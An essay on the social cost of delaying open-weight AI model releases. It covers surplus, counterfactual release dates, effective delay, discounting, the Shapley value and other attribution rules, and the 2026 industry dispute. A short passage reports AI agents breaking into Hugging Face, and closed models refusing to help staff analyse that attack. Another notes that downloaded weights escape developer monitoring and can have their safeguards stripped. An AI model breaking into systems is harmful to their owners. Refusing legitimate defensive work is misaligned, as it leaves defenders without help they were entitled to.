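# The social cost of delayed release of open-weight AI models

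## What a delayed open-weight release is and what counts as its social cost

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A release is delayed if the developer publishes the model later than it could have, and withholding a model is a delay with no end date. The social cost of a delay is the total benefit that society loses because of it, minus the harm it prevents. Researchers have estimated parts of this cost, but no published study measures the net cost of an actual delay, and the companies that argue over open weights mostly do so without figures.

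### Downloaded weights and hosted access

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. A large model has billions of them, and anyone who has them can run the model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, prefer "open-weight" to "open source" because developers who publish weights often keep back the training data or the full code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists sixteen notable open releases, none of which includes the description of training data that the standard definition of open source requires. The weights are what matter for the social cost of a delay, because users can run a model and train it further without the original data.

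The usual alternative to open-weight release is hosted access, where the developer keeps the weights on its own servers. Customers' programs send requests to the model and receive its answers through an application programming interface (API).

People who run a model on their own hardware can keep sensitive data in-house, use the same version for as long as they like, and fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples) without asking permission. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) weigh these advantages against the price of the hardware, which they put at $200,000 or more in early 2025 for the chips needed to run Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model of the time. Small models run on a personal computer. Users who can't afford the hardware for a large model can use an independent host. Any company with servers can offer an open-weight model, and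 competition among hosts pushes the price toward the cost of computing. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* credits this effect for much of the success of Chinese models.

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, the main public repository for open models, and Hugging Face's staff wanted an AI model to help analyze the attack. Closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable, blocked the work because it looked like an attack, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Hugging Face turned instead to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

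That freedom also creates the risk. A developer that hosts a model can monitor its use, cut off an abusive customer, update the safeguards or shut the model down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these powers and notes that the developer loses them over any copy that someone downloads. The new holder can remove the safety mechanisms and pass the result on without the developer's knowledge. A developer that waits can still publish later, whereas publishing the weights is irreversible. Economists use the term "option value of waiting" for the gain from postponing an irreversible step until more is known.

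Some arrangements fall between an API and a public download, such as access for approved researchers only. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes staged release as opening access gradually so that developers and defenders can watch what happens at each step.

Delays have taken different forms. In 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 over fears of misuse (Axios, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, 2026). In 2025, the company postponed an open-weight model shortly before launch and gave no new date. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that once weights are out "they can't be pulled back" (VentureBeat, *Mira Murati says her startup Thinking Machines will release new product*).

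On 14 August 2026, Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, while selected security partners worked with the model in controlled environments. A period in which chosen defenders have a model before the public does is a defender-first window. Meta kept Muse Spark proprietary from April 2026 before it released an open-weight version, according to The Indian Express' *Meta’s open-weight gambit points to AI’s changing global play*. When people can already use a model through its developer, a delay in releasing the weights deprives them only of the added benefit of having the model rather than renting it.

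### Benefits lost minus harms avoided

As a formula:

social cost of delay = gross benefit loss − harms avoided

The gross benefit loss is everything people would have gained from the model during the delay. If the harms avoided are larger than this loss, the social cost is negative and the delay was worthwhile. Gross benefit loss and harms avoided both draw on concepts from welfare economics, and an example with one customer and invented prices is enough to illustrate them.

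Suppose a translation company would pay up to $500 a month to use a new open-weight model, and an independent host would charge it $200. Its **consumer surplus**, the most it would pay minus the price, is $300 a month. If the developer delays the release, the company instead uses a closed model that it values at $450 a month and that costs $350. Its surplus falls to $100, so the delay costs the company $200 a month.

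**Producer profit** also changes. The host would have earned $200 a month in revenue and spent $170 on computing, so it loses $30 in profit. The provider of the closed model charges the company $350 and spends $250 to serve it, so it gains $100. Together, the three lose 200 + 30 − 100 = $130 a month. Counting only the customer's $200 loss would overstate the total by about half.

Some of what customers lose is a **transfer**, a gain to one party that is an equal loss to another. For example, a law firm might have stayed with the closed model even if the open weights had come out, but the provider would have cut its price from $350 to $300 to keep such customers. The delay therefore moves $50 from the law firm to the provider and leaves total welfare unchanged. Total welfare does fall if the higher price drives away a customer who values the service at $320 and costs $250 to serve, because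 $70 of value is lost. A government that counts only its own residents' welfare may also treat the $50 as a loss if the provider is abroad.

**Spillovers** fall on people who neither release nor directly use the model. If a researcher with the weights finds a way to save 1,000 hospital patients $5 each, the $5,000 is added to the sum even though the patients never used the model. If someone else uses the same weights to break into a stranger's computer, the $2,000 repair bill is subtracted.

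**Discounting** converts later amounts into today's money. At 5 per cent a year, $1,000 that arrives six months late is worth about $976 now, so a delay that only postpones a single gain of $1,000 costs $24. If the gain is $1,000 a month, a six-month delay costs close to $6,000, because releasing a model later doesn't delay when it goes out of date, and the missed months are never recovered. The same arithmetic applies to harms. Postponing a single $1,000 repair bill by six months saves $24, but if somebody uses that time to fix the weakness, the delay saves nearly all of the $1,000.

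### Three different questions

One developer's delay, a rule that delays every developer, and a complete absence of open-weight models can have very different social costs, because each cost depends on what users have to fall back on. People who argue about open weights often treat the three as one question. The translation company, which would get a $300 surplus from the model it is waiting for, might face the following.

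| What happens | What the company uses instead | Its surplus per month | Its loss per month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One developer delays | A rival's new open-weight model | $280 | $20 |
| A rule delays all new open-weight models | Last year's open-weight model | $200 | $100 |
| No open-weight models exist | A closed model through an API | $100 | $200 |

These prices are also invented, but the mechanism is general. The same customer's loss is ten times larger in the bottom row than in the top one, and only the available substitutes differ. Attackers have substitutes too, so if one developer waits while a rival publishes a similar model, a criminal uses the rival's model and the delay prevents little harm. A rule requiring all developers to wait prevents more, provided it also binds those abroad.

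Much of the available evidence belongs to the bottom row. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of what open-weight models contribute to the economy, so they cite estimates from neighbouring fields. These include a European Commission estimate that open science adds €65–95 billion a year to the EU's output, and an econometric estimate that open-source software contributes about 2.2 per cent of national output in the long run. Both figures describe decades of work by very many people, so they can't be used to work out the cost of a two-week wait for one model. In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, worried that losing access to all Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". He is probably right, but that would be a far larger loss than any single developer can cause by delaying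 a release.

Rules could also shorten delays. The Manhattan Institute, a US think tank, proposes that leading American laboratories commit to publishing open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations, in return for legal protection when they cooperate on security. These laboratories do not currently release even their older models, so some weights would come out earlier under such a rule.

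### The dispute in 2026

Public debate in July 2026 mixed the three questions together. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had come close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration was considering action against open models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). On 24 July a group of technology companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It had 77 signatories three days later, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*, and 235 by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Google, Nvidia, Meta and OpenAI signed, although OpenAI had been warning policymakers in Washington about the risks of powerful open-weight models.

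Microsoft and the other signatories say that restrictions would harm the public in several ways. Start-ups, universities and public institutions could no longer build on advanced models without training their own or paying top prices for every task. Competition among sellers of models, chips, cloud services and applications would weaken, and prices would rise. Customers would be locked into one provider. Defenders against cyberattacks would lack models as capable as the attackers'. The signatories concede that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they oppose prohibition and "premature restrictions", and a developer that holds one model back for some weeks is doing neither. Their list is a good guide to which losses to count, but they say very little about how large those losses would be under a short delay. Many of them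 also sell the chips, servers and hosting on which open-weight models run.

Anthropic, the developer of the closed Claude models, did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded on 27 July in a post on the company's website. He wrote that Anthropic had never called for a ban, and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good" that costs nothing beyond the computing needed to run them. He accepted the letter's points about access and customer control, and accepted its point about competition for at least some uses. He rejected its claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worries most about biology, where a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with common materials, while defence against it would take years even if all went well. He wants mandatory safety tests before release for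 every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and says the tests would have to be worldwide to work. This would be a rule on all developers, in the terms used above, and the delay it caused would depend on how long the tests take and whether a model passes.

Anthropic has since offered some evidence that delay can be useful. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Anthropic at first gave its model Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had anything similar. This supports giving defenders early access, but Mythos Preview is a closed model that Anthropic could have withdrawn at any time, and the number of vulnerabilities found doesn't measure how much damage was avoided. Anthropic also has a commercial interest. Critics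 such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, say that scrutiny of open models could entrench the largest companies. Amodei denies ever seeking protection from competitors.

Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up of the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, stands between the two camps. It publishes open-weight models itself. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) warns that without strong open-weight models, the knowledge of how to train and run AI could end up in a few laboratories, but also that indiscriminate release is unsafe. The lab's rule is to choose "the most open option the evidence supports" at each step, moving through monitored API access, hosted fine-tuning and access for vetted defenders quickly enough that what defenders learn stays useful. A model that the lab holds back today may be safe to publish later, once defences have improved. This is the option value of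 waiting, although the paper does not use that term.

Thinking Machines applied the rule to its own model Inkling. After internal tests, tests by four outside organisations and an attempt to fine-tune the model toward its worst behaviour, it concluded that releasing the weights would probably add no material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. This judgement about marginal risk answers the question about one developer. But if attackers already have access to comparable models, many of Inkling's would-be users could have used those models too, and a delay would have harmed those users less.

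Neither the July letter nor Amodei's reply quantifies any of this. To estimate the social cost of a particular delay, one must first establish who would have released what, and when, if the developer had not waited. The next step is to estimate how much of each gain or harm to attribute to the delayed model, because several models and a good deal of human work usually contribute to it. One can then value the lost use, the effect on competition, and what researchers and local users lose by not having access. Subtracting the harm that the delay avoids gives the net social cost.

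## Choosing the comparison: what would have happened without the delay

The cost of a delay is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if the developer had not waited. Nobody can observe the second course of events, called the counterfactual, so anyone who estimates the cost has to choose one. Four choices matter most, and any one of them can change the estimate severalfold: when the weights would otherwise have come out, whether people can use the model through its developer during the delay, whether rivals publish comparable models anyway, and whether other developers change their plans because of the delay.

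### The release date that would have held

The simplest way to measure a delay is to count the days from when a model is announced to when its weights are published. This works for GPT-2, which gives a delay of 264 days. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced the model on 14 February 2019. The largest version came out on 5 November, according to The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

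The same method fails for gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that OpenAI released on 5 August 2025 (*Introducing gpt-oss*, 2025). *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a theoretical study of release policies, dates the announcement and the weights to the same day, so the count from one to the other is zero. Yet OpenAI had already postponed the release twice. It first planned to publish before the end of June (The Decoder, *OpenAI postpones open-weight AI until summer*). On 10 June, Altman wrote that the model needed longer because the research team had done something "unexpected and quite amazing" (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI is delaying its next model*, 2025). A month later, days before the planned launch, he postponed it again for more safety tests (The Decoder, *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*, 2025). The delay was 36 days if counted from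 the end of June, or about three weeks if counted from the week in July when OpenAI had meant to launch.

The right count depends on the decision under study. In June, if Altman's account is accurate, the team kept working because it could make the model better. Users lost some weeks of access to a weaker model and then got a stronger one, so an estimate that starts in June must count the improvement as a benefit of the delay. The July postponement is closer to a pure delay, because OpenAI had been ready to publish and chose to test for longer. An estimate of what users lost because of the extra safety tests should therefore use the three weeks.

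Moonshot opened hosted access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that it kept the promise, releasing them eleven days after hosted access began. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes work during that interval with hosting companies and with the volunteers and firms that maintain open-source software for running models. K3's unusual design made it hard to reuse earlier computations in the standard way, and Moonshot had written a fix for vLLM, a widely used program of this kind, to release with the model. If the weights had been released on 16 July, users would have had to run K3 without that fix. Some of the eleven days went on preparation that users needed anyway, so the avoidable delay was probably shorter.

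| Model | Start of the count | Weights published | Days | Access in the meantime |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, largest version | Announcement, 14 February 2019 | 5 November 2019 | 264 | Smaller versions, released in stages |
| gpt-oss | First target, end of June 2025 | 5 August 2025 | 36 | None |
| gpt-oss | Second target, week of 14 July 2025 | 5 August 2025 | 18–22 | None |
| Kimi K3 | Hosted access, 16 July 2026 | 27 July 2026 | 11 | Through Moonshot, with limits |

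Commey proposes that release records include four dates for every model: when it was announced, when hosted access began, when the weights were published, and when each group of users could run it. The gpt-oss case requires a fifth, the date the developer had planned to publish.

### Hosted access, rivals and imitators

Hosted access reduces most customers' losses from a delay. In the earlier example, the delay cut the translation company's surplus from $300 a month to $100. If the developer offers the delayed model through its own API for $260 a month, the surplus is $240 and the monthly loss is $60 instead of $200. A hospital that is not allowed to send patient records to an outside server gets no benefit from the API, so its loss is unchanged.

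In the eleven days between K3's launch and the release of its weights, anyone with an account could use the model, but developers could not inspect it, modify it or run it themselves, as Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported on launch day. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, planned to test K3 only after the weights were public, according to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Three days after the launch, Moonshot also stopped taking new subscribers because demand had outgrown its computing capacity, Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reported. If the weights had been public, other companies could have added capacity. An estimate of the delay's social cost is therefore too low if it assumes that every would-be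 customer could use K3 from 16 July.

Rivals can also shorten the wait. On the day in July 2025 when OpenAI postponed gpt-oss for the second time, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K2. Chen reported in *Chinese unicorn Moonshot launches AI model Kimi K2 in red-hot open-source market* that K2 has a trillion parameters. Only hosting companies and large organisations can easily run a model of that size. Their customers had a new open-weight model at once and may hardly have noticed OpenAI's delay. The larger gpt-oss model runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one needs only 16, so someone waiting for a model of either size could not use K2 instead. If a government rule had postponed every open release that month, K2 would not have appeared either, and OpenAI's delay would also have harmed the people who were able to use K2.

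The fourth choice, what to assume about how other developers react, is the easiest to overlook. GPT-2 provides the best evidence, which is mixed. Several developers followed OpenAI's example. By August 2019 more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, but none had published a model as large as the version OpenAI was holding back. Hugging Face decided against releasing the large model, and researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI kept back the large versions of Grover, a similar text generator. OpenAI described both teams as having explicitly adopted its approach. AI21 Labs published only a version of its own generator that was about as large as the models already public. OpenAI's decision therefore seems likely to have delayed other developers' models too. An estimate that holds rivals' behaviour fixed leaves out both the benefits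 lost and the harms avoided through those further delays.

Other researchers responded to the delay by building a replacement. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, trained their own copy of the largest GPT-2 at Brown University and published the weights before OpenAI did. This shortened the wait, but training the same kind of model a second time cost money that nobody would have spent without the delay. That cost belongs in the gross benefit loss. Anyone who assumes that OpenGPT-2 would have been built anyway will count the shorter wait but leave out the cost of the extra training.

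OpenAI acknowledged in November that other developers had released larger language models since August. It kept to its schedule anyway to give the field a complete example of a staged release. People who could use those larger models probably lost very little from the last weeks of the 264-day delay.

### Effective delay

The effective delay is the time that a particular group of users actually goes without the capability. It ends when the weights come out or when the group can use a substitute, whichever is earlier. If d is the length of the announced delay and T is the time until the group has a substitute, then

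effective delay = min(d, T)

where "min" means the smaller of the two numbers. If a developer postpones a model for six months and a group finds an equally good one after two, the group's effective delay is two months. If the group already has such a model, its effective delay is zero, however long the developer waits.

Because T differs between groups, so does the effective delay. In July 2025 it may have been close to zero for a customer of a company that hosted K2, and three weeks for someone with a single graphics chip who had found no good small model. A public agency that refuses to use Chinese models would also have waited three weeks, whatever its hardware. The total loss is the sum of each group's monthly loss multiplied by its own effective delay. Using a single average delay for everyone gives too low a total if the people who wait longest also lose the most each month. That is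 quite likely, since people often wait longer and lose more because few models meet their needs.

Many substitutes are almost as good as the delayed model. In the earlier example, the translation company was only $20 a month worse off with a rival's new open-weight model than it would have been with the model it was waiting for. Suppose the delay lasts six months and the rival's model arrives after two. The company loses $200 a month for two months and $20 a month for the other four, a total of $480. Without the rival's model, it would have lost $1,200. Treating the rival's model as a perfect substitute would give an estimate of $400.

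A forecast based on a substitute's average arrival time can easily overstate the effective delay. Suppose a developer announces a six-month delay, and a substitute is equally likely to arrive after two months or after ten. The effective delay will be two months if the substitute comes early and six if it comes late, because the release ends the wait at six. The expected effective delay is therefore four months, although the substitute's average arrival time is six. Commey instead assumes that, until a substitute appears, it is equally likely to appear at any moment. For an announced delay d and an average arrival time A, the expected effective delay is then A(1 − e^(−d/A)). If both are six months, this is 3.8 months.

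Users also need time to put a model to work. Commey treats the release of the weights and the start of effective use as separate events, and with good reason. K3's weights fill 1.56 terabytes, as Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, noted when they appeared, and Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run them. Suppose a hospital needs three months after a release to install and test a model, and could have a substitute running four months from now. Without the delay, it would start using the new model in month three. With a six-month delay, it starts using the substitute in month four. The hospital loses one month, although the simple formula gives four. If s is the set-up time, and T is the time until a substitute is running, the corrected formula is

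effective delay = min(T, d + s) − min(T, s)

This reduces to the simple formula when s is zero. The effective delay is zero if the substitute would be running before the new model could have been.

### Two time patterns

The effective delay alone does not determine the loss. It also matters what happens after the release.

In the catch-up pattern, once the delay ends, users move immediately to the position they would have reached without it. This pattern fits a company whose software already calls an open-weight model through a host and can switch to a new one by changing a line of code. The loss is the monthly value of the model multiplied by the effective delay in months. A company that loses $200 a month for three months loses $600 in total.

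In the shift pattern, the whole path of adoption starts later. People must learn what the model can do, adapt it and build products on it, and none of this begins until they can use the weights. Every later benefit then arrives late. Let B be the present value of all those benefits if there is no delay, meaning their total worth in today's money. A delay of d years at a discount rate of r reduces their worth to B multiplied by e^(−rd). The loss is the difference:

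loss = (1 − e^(−rd)) × B

With B = 100, a discount rate r of 5 per cent a year and a delay d of half a year, the loss is 100 × (1 − e^(−0.025)), or about 2.5. If a substitute lets people begin earlier, the shorter effective delay replaces d.

The result depends heavily on the discount rate. Commey applies the same factor to benefits that start only when a defender-first window ends, but uses 35 per cent a year as an illustrative rate. At that rate, a half-year delay reduces the value of those benefits by 16 per cent.

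The 2.5 per cent figure usually understates the loss for a model that may be out of date in two years. The shift formula assumes that a delay moves the end of the benefits as well as their beginning, but a model that one developer holds back usually goes out of date when it would have anyway. The figures below show the loss from a half-year delay under several assumptions, for a hypothetical model that is useful for two years and worth 100 in present value, again discounted at 5 per cent.

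| What happens to use of the model | Loss out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Everything moves back half a year, including the date when the model becomes obsolete | 2.5 |
| Use would have grown steadily from zero; users catch up at once; obsolescence date fixed | 7 |
| Use would have been constant; users catch up at once; obsolescence date fixed | 26 |
| Use grows steadily from zero, but only from the release; obsolescence date fixed | 44 |

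The bottom row is so high because the delay cuts off the last six months of the model's life, when the most people would have been using it. In the row above, the model loses a quarter of its useful life, and slightly more than a quarter of its value because early benefits count for more. If a constant benefit lasted forever, the catch-up and shift patterns would produce the same loss.

The counterfactual often determines which row applies. When one developer delays one model, the model's date of obsolescence is more or less fixed. When a rule delays every release by half a year, the successors also come half a year later, so the top row is the better guide. But B must then include the benefits of all future open-weight models. If the single model is worth 100 and all of them together are worth 5,000, a half-year shift loses about 123, which is only about 2.5% of the total but more than the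 entire value of the single model.

### How far open models lag behind closed ones

T, the time to a substitute, is the hardest number to find. Researchers have measured a similar quantity, the time open-weight models take to match closed ones. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, took the best closed model in each week and counted the weeks until an open model scored at least as well. On GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions, the average was 27 weeks in the first half of 2024, 17 weeks in the second half, and 13 weeks in the first half of 2025. Catch-up times also fell on other tests.

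These averages are shorter than the full lead of a new closed model because each week's figure counts only the time left until an open model matches the best closed model of that week. The figure therefore falls week by week and jumps up again whenever a better closed model appears.

AISI compared release dates instead. In July 2026 it reported that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyberattack tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. The four-month figure comes from 70 separate tasks, on which GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. The seven-month figure comes from simulated computer networks that a model must attack in many steps without help, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus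 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI regards the network results as weaker evidence because it used only a few networks. It also warns that the lag may not stay this short, since two closed models released in April 2026 had made unusually large advances. The Decoder reported that in a later joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, K3 beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models.

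These lags can be longer or shorter than T, the time to a substitute, because they cover a different period. A lag runs from the release of a closed model until an open one matches it, while T runs from the day an open-weight model would have come out until its users can obtain another model.

T would have been shorter for GLM-5.2. If Z.ai had withheld it in June 2026, the effective delay would have been at most eight weeks for a security company with enough chips to run Moonshot's K3, which is better at cyber tasks and had its weights published on 27 July. GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the closed models, however.

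In an invented example, a closed model comes out in January, the best open-weight model matches it in April, and the second-best does so in August. The measured lag is three months. If the developer of the best open-weight model withholds it, users of open-weight models must wait four more months, until August. The published lags depend on when the leading open-weight models actually came out, so delaying one of those models would change the lag itself.

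A match on a test is also a poor guide to whether a model is good enough for a given user. GLM-5.2's lag was almost twice as long on the simulated networks as on the separate tasks, and neither test covered translation or medicine. Commey distinguishes the lag between release dates from the time a given attacker or defender needs to get a usable substitute, and finds no measurements of the second. Even in the GLM-5.2 example, the eight-week figure applies only to organisations that can run K3 or pay a host to run it. A bank that keeps its data in-house and has only eight chips would have had to wait for a smaller model.

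## Attribution: how much of a gain or harm belongs to one model

After choosing a comparison, one must still decide how much of a gain or harm to attribute to the delayed model. This attribution share depends heavily on the rule used. For example, the coding company Cursor built its model Composer 2 by further training Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. By May 2026, Cursor's revenue was reportedly running at more than $2 billion a year, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). One could credit K2.5 with all of that revenue, or with a quarter of it, because about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 went into the base model. One could also credit it with almost nothing if Cursor could have started from another open-weight model that was nearly as good.

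### Separating the model from everything around it

A new open-weight model usually offers both better answers and public weights. In the earlier example, the translation company's monthly surplus is $300 with the new model's weights, $240 with the same model through the developer's API, and $100 with a rival's closed model. Of the $200 gain over the rival's model, $140 comes from the new model's capability and $60 from its openness.

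Real data rarely allow such a clean split. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) compared about 6,400 language-model researchers with about 4,800 people who worked on popular software outside AI, before and after Meta released its LLaMA model to researchers on 24 February 2023. After the release, the researchers' activity on the code-sharing site GitHub rose by 40 to 140 per cent relative to the comparison group, depending on the method and period. But OpenAI launched GPT-4 less than three weeks after LLaMA, and the rise was smaller, though still large, when Habibi counted only activity before that launch. Some of the later rise may be due to GPT-4, or researchers may have needed time to start new projects. None of these figures separates the effect of having the weights from the effect of having a better model.

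Other researchers have divided the credit for AI progress among computing power, data and algorithms, which skilled workers largely produce. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) attributes roughly 30 to 55 per cent of the improvement in image recognition to extra computing power, and finds better algorithms about as important. These shares may not be stable, because *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the measured gain from better algorithms depends strongly on how much computing power developers use with them.

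Estimating the cost of a delay doesn't require this split, because the developer has already paid for training by the time it decides whether to publish, and waiting doesn't bring the money back. The costs of using the model do matter. If a hospital gains $10,000 a month from a model and spends $7,000 a month on the chips and staff to run it, the model contributes at most $3,000 a month.

### Three attribution rules

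Let N be the set of all available models and n their number. Let v(S) be the value society gets if only the models in a subset S of N are available, with v(S) = 0 if S is empty.

**Leave-one-out** credits model i with the value with the model minus the value without it:

credit of i = v(N) − v(N without i)

It answers the question "What would people lose if this model alone were missing?"

**Pro-rata** attribution divides the total value by usage. If uᵢ is the use of model i, measured for example in downloads, and U is the use of all models together, then

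credit of i = (uᵢ / U) × v(N)

It answers the question "Which models do people use to get the value they now enjoy?"

The **Shapley value**, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, is a model's average contribution over all orders of arrival. Imagine that the models appear one at a time, and note how much model i adds when its turn comes. Then repeat this for every possible order and take the average:

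credit of i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of models that excludes i, and |S| is the number of models in the set. The fraction is the share of all n! orders in which exactly the models in S arrive before i. This rule is meant for dividing credit among contributors for what they produced together.

*Compositional RL* (2026) uses the Shapley value to measure what each language model adds to a team, and gives the standard argument for doing so. The Shapley value is the only rule under which the shares add up to the total, interchangeable models get equal credit, a model that never changes the result gets none, and the credits from two separate problems can be added together.

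### Two interchangeable models

Suppose models A and B are interchangeable, so that together they yield 100, the same as either alone. Under leave-one-out, each is credited with 0, because the other would fully replace it. Under the Shapley value, each is credited with 50, the average of the 100 it adds if it arrives first and the 0 it adds if it arrives second. If 70 per cent of users choose A, pro-rata attribution by use gives 70 to A and 30 to B.

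Now suppose A is slightly better, so that A alone yields 110 and B alone still yields 100. Everyone uses A when both are available, so the total is 110. Under leave-one-out, A's credit is 110 − 100 = 10. A's Shapley value is 60, the average of 110 when A arrives first and 10 when it arrives second.

| Rule | A, if equal | B, if equal | A, if better | B, if A is better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
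| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Pro-rata by usage | 70 | 30 | 110 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 50 | 50 | 60 | 50 |

If models A and B are equal, society loses nothing when one developer delays and 100 when both do. Leave-one-out gives the correct loss for a single delay, and also for a joint delay if A and B are removed as a single unit. Adding their separate leave-one-out credits would give 0 for the joint delay instead of 100.

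Neither kind of delay causes a loss of 50. The Shapley value equals the expected loss from A's delay only when B has a 50 per cent chance of being available. If B's chance is 90 per cent, the expected loss is 10. Anyone who can estimate that chance should use it to calculate the expected loss directly.

Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, argues that people should nevertheless use the Shapley value to make decisions. In one example, two donors have $1,000 each. Together they can fund a project worth 15, or each can separately fund one worth 10. Leave-one-out credits each donor with the full 15 for the joint project, so both choose it and the world gets 15 instead of 20. The Shapley value credits each with only 7.5 for the joint project, so both choose the separate projects.

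This works while both donors can still change their minds. If one has already paid for the joint project and can't get the money back, the other adds 15 by joining and 10 by going elsewhere, so a credit of 7.5 would be misleading. Publishing weights is also irreversible, so a developer whose rival has already released an equal model should take that release as given and use leave-one-out. Sempere's argument is more relevant to developers who could still agree to wait together.

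The Shapley value also depends on how the models are grouped. Suppose A's developer publishes a small and a large version, and either alone would yield the full 100. Each of the three models then gets 33, so A's developer gets 67 and B's gets 33, though the total is still 100. Alibaba's Qwen3 family has 66 models (Lambert and Brand 2026, *The ATOM Report*), so the grouping could matter a great deal.

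### How the same benefit gets counted twice

Pro-rata shares need a measure of use, and the available measures give different results. Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 open language models. From their figures, Meta's Llama family had about 23 per cent of downloads from November 2023 to March 2026. In February 2026 it had 11 per cent of new derivative models, which others make by adapting a base model. In January 2026 it had no share of the traffic among the ten most-used open models on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to hosted models. If open models were worth $1 billion in total, Llama's share would be $230 million, $110 million or nothing, depending on the measure. Part of the difference is timing, since the download figure includes years when Llama was more popular.

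Download counts can misstate how much a model is used, because a company can download a model once and run it for millions of customers, while automated software may download one repeatedly without anyone using it. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of vLLM, whose automatic tests keep downloading OPT-125M, a small old model. The paper counts at most one download per user per day, and for some analyses it ignores downloads of models more than a year old. These adjustments make downloads a better measure of popularity, but downloads still don't measure how much a user gained.

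Derivatives also complicate attribution, because researchers can credit a download of an adapted model to either the adaptation or its base. Longpre and colleagues regard both choices as valid, but doing both counts the same download twice. The overlap is large because three groups that mainly repackage other developers' models, often by compressing them to run on cheaper hardware, had more than 22 per cent of recent downloads in the study's data. Among the most popular models, 7 per cent of downloads were of models at least two adaptations away from the original, so a careless count could include these downloads three times.

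*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces 146 derivatives of one IBM language model. Of the eighteen made directly from it, thirteen are only compressed copies. Adding up separate values for all 147 models would count much the same abilities many times. *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse* (2026) describes how models also appear in demos and tools on Hugging Face, so a researcher who counts someone's use of a demo may have already counted the download and adaptation that preceded it.

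Adding up the revenue of firms that sell to one another leads to double counting. Suppose a host charges a software firm $200 for running an open-weight model, the firm charges a lawyer $500 for a legal assistant built on it, and the lawyer charges clients $800 for the resulting work. The three payments add up to $1,500, but the clients' $800 already covers the other two. Estimating the model's contribution also requires subtracting from the $800 the cost of the computing and labour, and whatever the lawyer and clients would have gained with a substitute.

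Cursor's case has all of these complications. SpaceX bought the company in August 2026 at an implied value of $60 billion, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. A buyer pays for expected future profits, so adding the purchase price to Cursor's later earnings would count those profits twice.

Dividing revenue by share of computing doesn't solve the attribution problem. K2.5 accounted for about a quarter of the computing for Composer 2, so it would be credited with $500 million of $2 billion in revenue. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reported that Cursor then built Composer 2.5 on the same version of K2.5 but spent 85 per cent of the computing budget on its own training. K2.5's credit for the same revenue would fall to $300 million, although Cursor started from the same weights both times.

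The leave-one-out method instead measures how much worse off Cursor and its customers would have been with Cursor's second choice of base model. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company chose K2.5 by testing how much each model knew about coding, how well it tracked a program's state, and how well it predicted Cursor's own code, and by considering how efficiently it ran. If the second choice was close on these measures, K2.5's leave-one-out credit is small.

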